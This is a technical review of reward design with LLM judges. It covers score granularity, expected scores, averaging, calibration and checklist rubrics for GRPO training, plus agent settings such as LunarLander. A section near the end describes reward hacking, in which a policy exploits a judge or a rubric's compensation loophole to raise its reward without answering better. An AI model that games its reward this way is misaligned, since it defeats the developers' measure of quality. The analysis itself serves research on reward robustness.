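The most likely score is also less stable than the expected score. If 80 and 90 have almost equal probabilities, a tiny change in those probabilities can move the most likely score by ten points but hardly move the expected score. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that dividing a continuous opinion into grades can shift the rounded mean by at most one grade, while there is no such limit for the most likely score.

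A longer scale can still help printed scores. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation before scoring, the tie rate for its most likely scores fell from 13% on a 9-point scale to 9% on a 99-point scale, and accuracy rose from 85.1% to 86.1%. Llama's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 73.4%. Gondara and colleagues also found fewer ties for best response on a 0–100 scale than on a 1–5 scale. But expected scores without an explanation were at least as accurate on 9 points as on 99, so a developer who can read the probabilities has little reason to use a long scale.

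### Why written reasoning narrows the probabilities

In the accuracy table, the expected score was less accurate for all four judges when they wrote a short explanation before scoring. Its accuracy fell by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the most likely score. The drop was tiny for GPT-4o and large for the small models.

Explanations also made the judges' score distributions more concentrated. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution averaged 10.3% of the scale's range without an explanation and 3.9% with one. On a nine-point scale, that is a drop from about 0.8 points to 0.3. Llama's average fell from 10.1% to 6.0%.

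A judge that has just written "the answer misses the main point" has little choice left about the score. The probabilities at that moment depend on the explanation it happened to write, and another explanation might have led to a different score. In symbols, if $s$ is the score and $t$ is the written reasoning, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid t)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[s \mid t])$$

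The score probabilities after one explanation show only how much the score varies given that explanation, $\operatorname{Var}(s \mid t)$. A judge might notice a serious flaw in a response half the time and give it a 4, but miss the flaw the other half and give it an 8. The probabilities in each run would then look certain, even though the average score over runs is 6. The developer has to sample the reasoning more than once to see this uncertainty.

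Reasoning first did help the small models choose more accurately between two responses in one prompt. The results against reasoning also may not generalize, because Wang and colleagues used one prompt per setting, asked for only a brief explanation, and tested no judges with special training in reasoning. A judge can hardly check a proof or a long program without writing out its reasoning, so developers who need reasoning usually have to average several runs instead.

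### Averaging 32 judgments

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama models trained to reason as judges, using GRPO on pairs of responses with a known winner. The pointwise version takes one response at a time, reasons about it, and gives a score from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. During training, it received a reward of 1 when it scored the better response in a pair higher.

The table shows accuracy on PPE, a benchmark of response pairs labelled by human preference or by correctness. A greedy score comes from always choosing the most likely next token.

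| Judge | One greedy score | One sampled score | Average of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise J1, 8B | 54.5% | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| Pointwise J1, 70B | 57.8% | 57.9% | 70.0% |

Random sampling alone did little for either model, so most of the improvement comes from averaging. Part of the improvement comes from breaking ties, which the benchmark appears to count as errors. On the pairs labelled by correctness, the 8B judge's greedy scores were right 53.8% of the time and tied 9.4% of the time. Breaking every tie at random would have raised accuracy to 58.5%, compared with 60.7% from averaging 32 scores.

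The 70B judge's greedy scores were right 65.0% of the time. Breaking ties by coin toss would have raised that to about 71.9%, and averaging raised it to 74.8%. Random tie-breaking doesn't explain about two percentage points of the smaller judge's gain and three of the larger one's. A tie produces no preference in training, so the coin-toss figures are the fairer baseline for a reward.

These ties are striking because the scale already had 101 possible scores. The experiment doesn't include expected scores, which would be hard to compute when a score such as 7.5 takes several tokens. It therefore doesn't show whether a reasoning judge's token probabilities contain useful information.

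DeepSeek's generalist reward model, released in 2025, also combines several judgments. It samples them in parallel and takes a vote guided by a second model, called a meta reward model. If each judgment is a whole number from 1 to 10 and the vote adds them up, 32 judgments allow 289 different totals. According to figures that Whitehouse and colleagues collected, voting with 32 judgments raised the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 62.2% to 65.2% on PPE and from 86.0% to 90.4% on RewardBench. Some of this improvement may come from the meta reward model rather than from voting itself.

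Averaging a judge's probabilities before choosing a verdict can be more accurate than combining separate verdicts. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare two responses in both orders, with ties allowed. If the model prefers response A with a probability of 90% in one order and response B with a probability of 60% in the other, the two verdicts cancel out, but the average probability for A is 65%. On RewardBench, taking the most likely verdict from each order and then combining them gave an accuracy of 56.7%, while averaging the probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%.

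Rounding at the end can also discard the detail in a fine-grained score. *XDomainBench* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, averages three judgments between 0 and 1 and converts the result to pass or fail with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, averages of 0.55 and 0.95 would both become 1. That may be adequate for counting correct answers, but a policy trained on these pass-or-fail scores could not learn which answer was better.

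### Errors that averaging keeps

Averaging reduces only the errors that vary from run to run. If a judge's score for a response is its true quality plus a fixed bias $b$ and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent scores still has bias $b$, but its noise variance is $\sigma^2/n$. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian essay data, averaging 32 runs would cut the variance between runs from 1,877 to 59 but would not change the variance of 3,471 that comes from the judge's own bias on particular essays.

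GRPO cancels a constant bias in the judge's scores, but not a preference for certain kinds of response. Liu, Iter and colleagues found that even with 20 samples per summary, GPT-4 gave higher average scores to GPT-3.5's summaries than to those by professional writers, including when people preferred the writers' work. They warn that a model trained on such scores could learn the judge's preferences instead of readers' preferences.

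A preference for certain numbers also survives averaging. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure it by asking the judge for random numbers within the scale's range. An unbiased model would give each number the same probability. For each score $y$ they compute

$$B(y) = \log U(y) - \log P_{\text{random}}(y)$$

where $U(y)$ is the equal share and $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ is the probability the model gave. They add $\lambda B(y)$ to the judge's raw value for that score before turning the values into probabilities, and then take the expected score. The strength $\lambda$ is tuned on examples with human ratings.

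On a three-point scale, a model asked for a random number might answer 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%. When it judges a response, it might give them 20%, 30% and 50%, for an expected score of 2.3. The probability of a 3 is then lower than when the model was asked for a random number. With $\lambda = 1$, the correction changes the probabilities to 30%, 45% and 25%, and the expected score falls to 1.95.

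Asato and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The best results came from including the judging instructions in the request for random numbers, which shows that a model's bias towards certain numbers depends on the task. The average Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.619 to 0.715 on sentence similarity. Most of that gain came from Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average for the other four rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. The average correlation across all five models rose from 0.344 to 0.380 on the coherence of summaries.

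The correction barely helped when the models rated how helpful a response is, the task closest to a typical reward. The correlation rose from 0.130 to 0.138, while an older correction based on blank inputs reached 0.156. Four of the five judges gave most responses a 3 out of 4, although 4 was the most common human rating. The models showed little preference for 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction made 3 even more likely. Their habit of giving 3s seems to come from how they judge, which a test with random numbers can't detect.

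### Hidden probabilities and the price of repetition

Calculating expected scores requires access to the judge's probabilities, which commercial services often restrict. OpenAI's interface shows only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for nine grades but not for 99. When GPT-4o judged RewardBench on the longer scale without giving an explanation, the score tokens that Wang and colleagues could see held only 88% of its probability. If the hidden 12% belonged to scores averaging 20 points lower than the visible ones, the expected score would be 2.4 points too high.

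Researchers nevertheless use the method on long scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in fine-tuned models, takes expected scores from GPT-4o on a 0–100 scale. If GPT-4o assigns a 60% probability to a score of 30 and a 40% probability to a score of 40, the response gets a 34.

This works because GPT-4o can write each of those numbers as one token. Some other models write 85 as an 8 followed by a 5, so the probability of the 8 covers a score of 8 and every score in the eighties. To recover the whole distribution, the developer must supply each possible first digit in turn and read the probabilities for the next digit. A 1–9 scale avoids this problem because every score is a single digit.

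Sampling needs no access to probabilities, but it is slower and less exact. If a judge's scores on a 1–5 scale have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 20 samples has a standard error of 0.09, so a gap of 0.1 between two responses could easily be chance. Sampling also requires a temperature above 0, since otherwise the judge would mostly give the same score each time.

The compute needed for repeated judgments grows quickly in training. With 16 responses per prompt and 32 judgments per response, each prompt needs 512 judgments. The pointwise J1 judges wrote 300 to 400 tokens per judgment, so at that length each prompt would take roughly 150,000 to 200,000 tokens to judge.

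### Decimals that mean little

An expected score of 3.84 may be less accurate than it looks because the probabilities behind it may be badly calibrated. For example, events the judge considers 90% likely may not happen 90% of the time. *From Generation to Scoring* points out that dividing each probability by the total for "yes" and "no" makes them add up to 1 but doesn't make them accurate.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measured the problem on 490 pairs of responses. It compared two probabilities that response A was better, the judge's token probability and the one the judge stated when asked, with how often A actually was better. The table groups the pairs by the judge's probability.

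| Judge's probability for A | Token probability: average | Token probability: A better | Stated probability: average | Stated probability: A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

When the token probability that A was better was 98%, A was better only 61% of the time. The average error across the five groups was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. In the middle groups, a higher token probability didn't mean that A was better more often, though these groups may contain few pairs because most token probabilities were near 0 or 1.

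The greater danger in using expected scores as a reward is that they almost never tie exactly, so GRPO can magnify meaningless differences. If a judge gives four equally good responses pass probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. With pass/fail verdicts, all four would have received the same score. Rounding expected scores to steps wider than the judge's usual error would restore most such ties, and a developer can estimate that error by slightly rewording the prompt and measuring how much the scores change.

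## Training language models on coarse and fine judge scores

Finer scores break ties between responses, but they also add noise that GRPO magnifies. Researchers have to train policies to find out which effect is stronger. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues trained the same policies on pass/fail verdicts and on 0–10 ratings. The ratings produced slightly better policies on average, and most of the gain came with the stronger of the two judges.

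### Pass/fail against 0–10

Both policies were small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B, which is hardly larger than the policies, and GPT-OSS-20B. Every question had its own weighted checklist, and the judge assessed one criterion per call. It returned either a True/False verdict or a whole number from 0 (no match) to 10 (full satisfaction). The code combined the results into one reward, and GRPO compared eight responses to each question.

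Zhang and colleagues trained separate policies for medicine and science. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the medical policies on HealthBench and on held-out questions from RaR-Medicine, the dataset used to train them. It graded the science policies on ResearchQA, which covers 75 academic fields, and on held-out questions from RaR-Science.

The 0–10 reward had the higher mean in 10 of the 16 comparisons. It led in seven of the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of the eight with Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows seven of the 16 comparisons, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

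| Policy | Judge | Test set | Pass/fail | 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | RaR-Science | 0.334 ± 0.006 | 0.349 ± 0.005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | ResearchQA | 0.557 ± 0.007 | 0.589 ± 0.014 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | HealthBench | 0.261 ± 0.004 | 0.269 ± 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | RaR-Science | 0.302 ± 0.003 | 0.333 ± 0.019 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | RaR-Science | 0.516 ± 0.005 | 0.505 ± 0.002 |
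| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | HealthBench | 0.158 ± 0.014 | 0.164 ± 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | ResearchQA | 0.371 ± 0.021 | 0.400 ± 0.071 |

In the first five rows, the gap is larger than the sum of the two standard deviations. Four of those gaps favour 0–10 and one favours pass/fail. The other eleven gaps are small relative to the spread across runs. In the last row, for example, the 0–10 reward leads by 0.029, but its runs have a standard deviation of 0.071.

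Winning 10 of 16 comparisons is also weak evidence, because the 0–10 reward would win at least that many about 23% of the time if each comparison were a coin toss. Its seven wins out of eight with the stronger judge are more convincing, since chance alone would produce at least seven only 3.5% of the time. But each policy was scored on two tests, so those eight comparisons come from only four pairs of training setups. On average, the 0–10 reward raised the test score by 0.011 with GPT-OSS-20B and by less than 0.004 with Qwen2.5-3B. Switching from the smaller judge to the larger one while keeping pass/fail verdicts also raised the score by 0.011.

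Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with a judge of the same size. Training with the 0–10 reward gave higher scores on three of the four test sets, by 0.004 to 0.024, and a lower score on RaR-Medicine, by 0.010. They report no spreads for these scores, and each is the best from any checkpoint, which tends to inflate the scores of noisy runs.

### Where the gain might come from

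With pass/fail verdicts, 26% to 38% of response pairs tied during the first 80 training steps, and 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. The 0–10 ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the share of uniform groups in seven. Uniform groups were rare even with pass/fail verdicts because each reward combined several verdicts, so any benefit from finer scores had to come mostly from breaking ties in groups that already gave some signal.

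Zhang and colleagues suggest that fewer ties helped produce the better policies, but another of their experiments makes this less certain. When GPT-OSS-20B gave pass/fail verdicts on Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing an explanation, the share of uniform groups rose from 6% to 39% and the tie rate from 35% to 69%. Yet the resulting policy scored 0.262 on HealthBench and 0.323 on RaR-Medicine, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 for the policy trained on verdicts with explanations. Losing a third of the groups, at least early in training, did not measurably lower either score.

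The prompts also differed in order. The standard pass/fail prompt lists the explanation before the verdict, while the published 0–10 prompt lists the score before the explanation. This can matter. When Zhang and colleagues compared three orders for pass/fail judgments, giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings.

With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 0–10 reward still outperforms the verdict-first pass/fail reward in seven of eight comparisons, by about 0.01 on average. With Qwen2.5-3B, it does worse in all eight, by 0.015 on average. The finer scale therefore seems to help with the stronger judge whatever the order, while its few wins with the weaker judge may have come from putting the score first.

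### Judgment quality on two different yardsticks

The finer scale didn't consistently make the judges more accurate. Accuracy rose in three of four settings with Qwen2.5-3B but fell in all four with GPT-OSS-20B, the judge whose ratings trained better policies.

However, accuracy is measured differently for verdicts and ratings. Three stronger models provided the reference judgments. A pass/fail verdict counts as correct if it matches their majority, while a rating earns 1 minus its distance from their average rating, as a fraction of the range. Suppose the three models rate a criterion 8, 9 and 10, and the judge gives it a 7. The judge is 2 points from the average on a 10-point range, so its accuracy is 0.8. If all four had been asked for a verdict, they would probably have said True, and the judge's accuracy would have been 1. The fall in accuracy with GPT-OSS-20B could therefore reflect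 the stricter measure instead of worse judgment.

The same problem favours ratings when comparing stability. When the judges repeated their assessments five times, ratings agreed with one another more than verdicts did in seven of eight settings. But a two-point gap between ratings counts as 0.8 agreement, so a judge that wavers equally between 4 and 6 scores 90%, while one that wavers equally between True and False scores 50%. Neither measure tests whether the judge correctly ranks responses to the same question, which matters most for GRPO.

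Pass/fail did better on a third measure. In seven of eight settings, an auditing model found that the judge's explanations supported its pass/fail verdicts more often than they supported its ratings.

### Adding criteria without changing the scale

Many comparisons of reward designs change the criteria along with the scale. Gunjal and colleagues reported a gain over a plain 1–10 rating, but because they changed both, the gain is not evidence for a finer or coarser scale. They also tested one judge with the criteria added and the 1–10 rating kept, which isolates the value of the criteria.

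Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* and added a third reward with only two values. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 7,500 prompts from real conversations, with the much larger Qwen3-235B as the judge. The two-valued reward was 1 if the judge preferred the policy's response to one by GPT-4o, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average over six measures of chat and writing ability, graded by GPT-4o.

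| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.3 | 53.9 |
| Plain 1–10 rating | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| 1–10 rating with criteria for each prompt | 40.1 | 67.1 |
| Better or worse than GPT-4o's response | 39.9 | 67.0 |

Adding criteria to the 1–10 rating raised the average by about four points for each policy. The two-valued reward did as well as the rating with criteria, with a fifth as many possible scores. Seeing a strong response to the same prompt probably gives the judge a clear standard, as a checklist does, so the reward works like a pass/fail verdict with a separate pass mark for each prompt.

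The plain rating did worse than the two-valued reward on some tests, but for both policies it did better on creative writing and on the first version of Arena-Hard. Huang and colleagues report only the best result from each run and give no spreads, so the difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points between the last two rows means little. The four-point gaps are harder to dismiss because they appear for both policies.

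### When nearly every response gets full marks

A fine scale adds nothing if the judge gives almost everything the same score. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to write plans for programming problems. A second model, which didn't change during training, wrote code from each plan. The reward was

$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,q\,u$$

where $V$ is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise, $q$ is the quality of the plan from 0 to 1, and $u$ is how much the plan raises the second model's success rate.

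Han and colleagues normally got $q$ from a trained reward model. In one experiment, they replaced it with Qwen2.5-7B, prompted as a judge to rate the plan from 0 to 10 with one decimal place. The judge gave 573 of 600 logged plans a 10. Its scale allowed 101 scores, but the effective number of grades ($D_2$) was at most 1.1.

Because $q$ was almost always 1, the reward couldn't favour the better of two useful plans. Suppose two plans each raise the success rate by a third, but one is clear and the other has a gap in its reasoning. If $q$ is 1 for both, the second term adds 0.17 to each plan's reward. If $q$ were 0.9 for the clear plan and 0.5 for the other, it would add 0.15 and 0.08.

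The policy trained with the judge solved 51.5% of the test problems, compared with 52.3% for a policy rewarded only for passing tests and 54.9% for one trained with the reward model. The difference between the first two policies is about nine of the 1,228 problems, so it could easily be chance.

Han and colleagues trained the reward model on sets of plans for the same problem, each with one good plan and several containing deliberate errors. The labels for each aspect of a plan had only five grades, so the model's advantage didn't come from a finer scale. On held-out mathematics problems, it gave good plans an average score of 0.93 and flawed ones 0.27. Learning to tell apart plans for the same problem probably mattered more than the number of possible scores.

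### Partial credit for wrong answers

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, compared a graded and a two-valued reward without a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions using search and a calculator, and a program compared each answer with the known answer. The two-valued reward required an exact match. The graded reward was token F1, which measures how many words the two answers share.

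Average accuracy on five test sets was nearly the same with the graded reward (48.2%) as with exact match (48.0%), but the effect varied by test set. The graded reward raised accuracy from 40.4% to 41.6% on HotpotQA and from 21.1% to 22.9% on MuSiQue, which both ask factual questions that take several steps to answer. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and on FinQA, which asks about financial tables.

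Kumar and colleagues explain that a wrong digit or sign can make a numerical answer wrong even when it shares most of its words with the correct one. If the right answer is "14.2 percent", "14.3 percent" gets an F1 of 0.5. A judge that gives partial credit for a nearly correct drug dose would create the same problem.

The method uses a second network to predict the chance of success at each stage, and the advantage is the change in that prediction. Because the method doesn't calculate advantages from groups of responses, the result provides little evidence about uniform groups, and a finer reward could help less than it would under GRPO.

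### Fine scores in different units

Finer scores can also train worse policies than coarse ones when the numbers aren't comparable. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models on 12 programming contests with no known best solution. The contest software ran each program on ten test cases and scored the results, again without a judge. The table gives the policies' ratings on ALE-Bench, a set of similar contests.

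| Reward | Qwen3-8B | GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 845 | 805 |
| Average raw score | 903 | 886 |
| 1 for the program with the best average, 0 for the rest | 926 | 915 |
| Evenly spaced ranks on each test case | 960 | 931 |
| Ranks, with extra reward for the best | 987 | 962 |

The coarse winner-takes-all reward beat the raw score for both policies. Raw scores on one test case might differ by thousands of points and on another by tens, so the first case largely determines the average. Ranking the programs separately on each test case removes this problem and keeps more detail than picking a single winner.

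Several mediocre responses that follow the same approach can have a larger combined advantage than the best response. Giving the best program extra reward addresses this problem, which also affects judge scores. Suppose a judge scores eight responses 95, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80, 20 and 20. The best response gets an advantage of 1.02, and each response that scored 80 gets 0.48. If those five all follow the same mediocre approach, that approach gets a combined advantage of 2.39, more than twice that of the best response. A pass mark of 90 would reward only the best response.

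Criteria in a checklist can be scored in mismatched units even when they all have the same weight. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a judge whether a response met each criterion, and scored it by the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". The gap in this score between responses that met a criterion and responses that didn't varied greatly across criteria.

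If one response meets a criterion with a gap of 30 and another meets two criteria with gaps of 10 each, the first gains 30 points and the second 20, so the response that meets fewer criteria ranks higher. Pass/fail verdicts would avoid this, but they lose far more of the ranking to ties. The table shows how often Mistral-7B, a small judge, correctly ordered a whole group of responses by the number of criteria each truly met.

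| Score for each criterion | PointRubric | RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of log probabilities | 75.3% | 14.9% |
| Probability of "yes" | 74.6% | 13.5% |
| Pass/fail | 31.4% | 2.3% |

A single tie between responses of different quality counts as a failure for the whole group, which makes pass/fail scoring look especially bad. Forcing every criterion to have the same gap lowered the result for fine scores from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion.

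Fan and colleagues instead clip each criterion's score at a typical low and a typical high value for the current group. This limits how much any one criterion can contribute but keeps the differences among scores that fall between those two values. Among the methods they compared, clipping gave the best result on WritingBench, a writing benchmark, when used as a GRPO reward.

### Illusory advantage and pairwise comparison

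In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues call large advantages that come from tiny score differences "illusory advantage". Their evidence is the image-generation failure described earlier, in which images turned unnaturally dark as the reward rose. To fix this, they replace each image's score with its win rate in pairwise comparisons before GRPO calculates the advantages.

Wang and colleagues argue that this should help because win rates spread across the range from 0 to 1 and depend on the order of the images, which small errors in a score are less likely to change.

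Dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in spread, so the wider spread of pairwise win rates can't be their main benefit. Suppose a reward model scores four images 0.860, 0.861, 0.862 and 0.863. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If pairwise comparison puts the images in the same order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are the same.

Win rates limit the effect of an outlier. If the last score were 0.880, that image's advantage would be 1.73 when computed from the scores directly, and the other images' advantages would all be negative. With win rates, its advantage stays at 1.34. This protects the policy if 0.880 is an error, but hides a real difference if the image is much better than the rest.

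The greater potential benefit is a more accurate ranking, since a judge that compares two images side by side may detect differences that separate scores miss. But if all the images are equally good and the judge must always pick a winner, the win rates will usually differ by chance, and GRPO will turn those differences into full-sized advantages. Allowing ties would reduce this problem. Comparing every pair also takes more computation, with 28 comparisons for a group of eight.

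### Which rewards are easier to exploit

A policy exploits a judge when it raises its reward without giving better answers. Both graded and pass/fail scores might encourage this. A graded score can keep rising as the policy exploits the judge further, while a response that already passes a pass/fail verdict has no more reward to gain. But a pass/fail verdict gives full credit to a response that barely passes, so the policy may learn to do just enough to pass.

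A checklist's reward depends on how its criteria combine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a weakness called compensation, in which a response makes up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. For example, a medical checklist might have one critical criterion of weight 3, a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, and three easy criteria of weight 1 each. A response that omits the warning but meets the other criteria gets 0.5. If the judge can give half credit for a vague hint at the danger, a response that includes such a hint gets 0.75.

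One alternative is to combine criteria so that a response earns credit only if it meets all of them. With all four combined, both responses would get 0. This closes the loophole by making the reward coarser, which brings back the problem of uniform groups.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the combined reward from a checklist of pass/fail criteria as a proxy for real quality, so exploitation is a concern even without graded scores. A direct test would be to train one policy on pass/fail verdicts and another on graded scores from the same judge, and have an outside grader check both throughout training.

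The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who graded their trained policies with an outside model. The 0–10 reward did less well with the weaker judge, which may be because that judge's fine scores were easier to exploit. Ordinary noise in the scores could also explain the result, so it remains unclear whether policies exploit coarse or fine rewards sooner.

### Getting a signal from uniform groups

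Some ties come from the code instead of the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a formula that raises any negative total to 0. Suppose the positive criteria add up to 5 points and each serious error subtracts 4. A response that earns 3 points and makes one error gets −0.2 before this step, and one that earns 3 points and makes two errors gets −1. Both are raised to 0, so the policy can't learn that one error is better than two. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead gives credit for every error avoided, which keeps the rewards between 0 and 1 without clipping. The two responses would get 0.54 and 0.23.

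When the judge itself gives responses equal scores, a finer scale is the remedy that takes the least compute to try, because it needs no extra calls. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that even a small judge's probabilities often differ between responses that receive the same pass/fail verdict.

Adding criteria can also separate responses, but it requires more judge calls if each criterion is assessed separately. To reduce the number of calls, Zhang and colleagues had the judge assess the whole checklist at once. The share of uniform groups rose in all eight settings. In the worst case, with Qwen3-1.7B answering science questions and Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, it rose from 3% to 34%, and the policy's score on RaR-Science fell from 0.516 to 0.494. The smaller judge output True more often when it had many criteria to check, so a long checklist separated responses less than its length suggests.

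A developer can also keep the same judge and choose harder prompts. Prompts that the policy passes about half the time rarely produce uniform groups of eight. If the prompts are too hard, however, uniform groups become common again. At a pass rate of 2%, every response would fail in about 85% of groups.

Dropping uniform groups and sampling replacements avoids both changes, but the extra sampling needed depends on how common those groups are. With the checklists of Zhang and colleagues, at most 8% of groups were uniform, so replacing them would take at most about 9% more sampling. With a single verdict, it would take about 1.75 times as much sampling at a 90% pass rate and about 13 times as much at 99%. Dropping groups also leaves ties within the remaining groups, and it removes the easy prompts on which a policy could still learn to turn adequate answers into good ones.

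If every response fails, the judge's written comments can be more useful than a finer score. Huang and colleagues tested this on 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had failed four times each. The model solved none of them in four more attempts when told only that its answer was wrong. It solved 27.6% when given a written critique, and 30.4% when also given its other failed attempts.

Their training method builds on this result. When all eight responses to a prompt fail, the policy reads the failed responses and the judge's critiques and writes new versions. If one succeeds, it replaces a failed response in the group. In their version of GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the successful response gets an advantage of 0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each. Before the replacement, all eight had an advantage of 0.

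The method reduced the share of all-fail groups by about 32%. Compared with the same two-valued reward alone, it raised the average on the chat and writing tests from 39.9 to 50.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.0 to 69.3 for Qwen3-8B. One AlpacaEval measure accounts for over two fifths of the Llama gain. The method also trains the policy to revise answers, so the drop in all-fail groups isn't the only possible cause of the gains. Adding a revised response to every group did worse than adding one only where the policy was failing. The method doesn't help when every response passes, because a two-valued reward then can't show what could still be better.

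## Scores, ratings and comparisons for agents acting in environments

An agent that plays a game or controls a robot may take hundreds of actions before it succeeds or fails. Researchers call one complete attempt an episode. A judge can rate the whole episode, a short segment of it, or a single moment, for example from a camera image of the table in front of the robot.

Early in training, an agent may fail nearly every episode. An untrained robot arm might never touch the drawer it should open, so a pass/fail judge would give every attempt a 0 and the agent would learn nothing. The arm has to reach the handle, grip it and start pulling before the drawer opens fully. A scale with several grades can reward these steps, but only if the judge distinguishes between failures.

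When a judge rates every step, the lowest score on the scale also matters. Adding a constant to each score in a response group doesn't change the advantages, but adding it at each step of an episode raises the total for long attempts more than for short ones. Suppose a judge rates every step from 1 (no progress) to 5 (goal reached), and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. An agent that does nothing for 100 steps collects 100 points, while one that succeeds on step 10 might collect 14 (nine 1s and a 5). On a 0–4 scale, the same agents would collect 0 and 4 points.

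Developers can use a rating directly as the reward, or collect many ratings and train a reward model to predict them. In the second case, the agent learns from the reward model's output, which can take any value even if the ratings had only two or three grades.

### Yes/no answers and compared images

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used a yes/no answer from GPT-3 directly as the reward. In one task, an agent negotiated over books, hats and balls, and GPT-3 judged from three examples whether the agent had used a given style, such as stubbornness. GPT-3's answers were 90% accurate on average across four styles. Agents trained on those answers showed the right style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true reward.

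For one style, a small classifier trained on the same examples was about as accurate as GPT-3 but produced a much worse agent. About 70% of the negotiations during the agent's training lacked the style, and the classifier answered "no" 96% of the time, so it was often right but rarely gave the agent a reward to learn from. When most attempts fail, a yes/no judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognises the rare successes. Kwon and colleagues list the two-valued reward as a limitation and suggest using the model's probabilities instead.

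A year later, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, tested vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on seven simulated tasks such as opening a drawer and folding a cloth. The model either scored one image from 0 to 1 or chose which of two images was closer to the goal. In both cases, the answers trained a reward model. For comparisons, the reward model assigns each image a reward $r$, and the predicted probability that image A is better than image B is

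$$P(A \text{ better}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Comparisons produced better agents on all seven tasks. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on scores gave a reward of 0 throughout a successful demonstration. Wang and colleagues think most of its training scores were 0, so it could keep its error small by always predicting 0. A comparison can still rank the image with the drawer slightly further open above the other.

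The comparisons were generally more accurate when the two images differed clearly in progress. The model could decline to choose, in which case the training code discarded the pair. The experiment tested only one scoring prompt, so it doesn't show that every kind of score would do worse than comparisons.

### Ranking landers instead of scoring them

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compared scores with rankings using more recent judges on LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land on a pad. Yu collected 279 groups of attempts from five stages of training, with 2,046 text descriptions in all. Within each group, the descriptions started at the same time step and continued to the end of each attempt. They included positions, engine use and the outcome.

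Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the descriptions in three ways: by scoring each one from 0 (very bad) to 10 (ideal), by ranking all the descriptions in a group with ties allowed, and by comparing two at a time. The correct order came from the simulator's reward, summed from that time step to the end, with later rewards counting slightly less. The table shows the share of pairs in the correct order, with a tie counting as half.

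| Judge | Scores | Rankings | Direct comparisons | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

The stronger judge ranked more accurately than the weaker one but scored less accurately. Its scores were polarised, with 274 descriptions getting a 0 and 731 a 9. Half of the pairs within a group tied in its scores, but only 2.7% tied in its rankings.

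Attempts within a group were similar, which probably added to the ties. Even if all the remaining descriptions had shared a single score, two descriptions drawn at random from the whole set would have tied at most 40% of the time.

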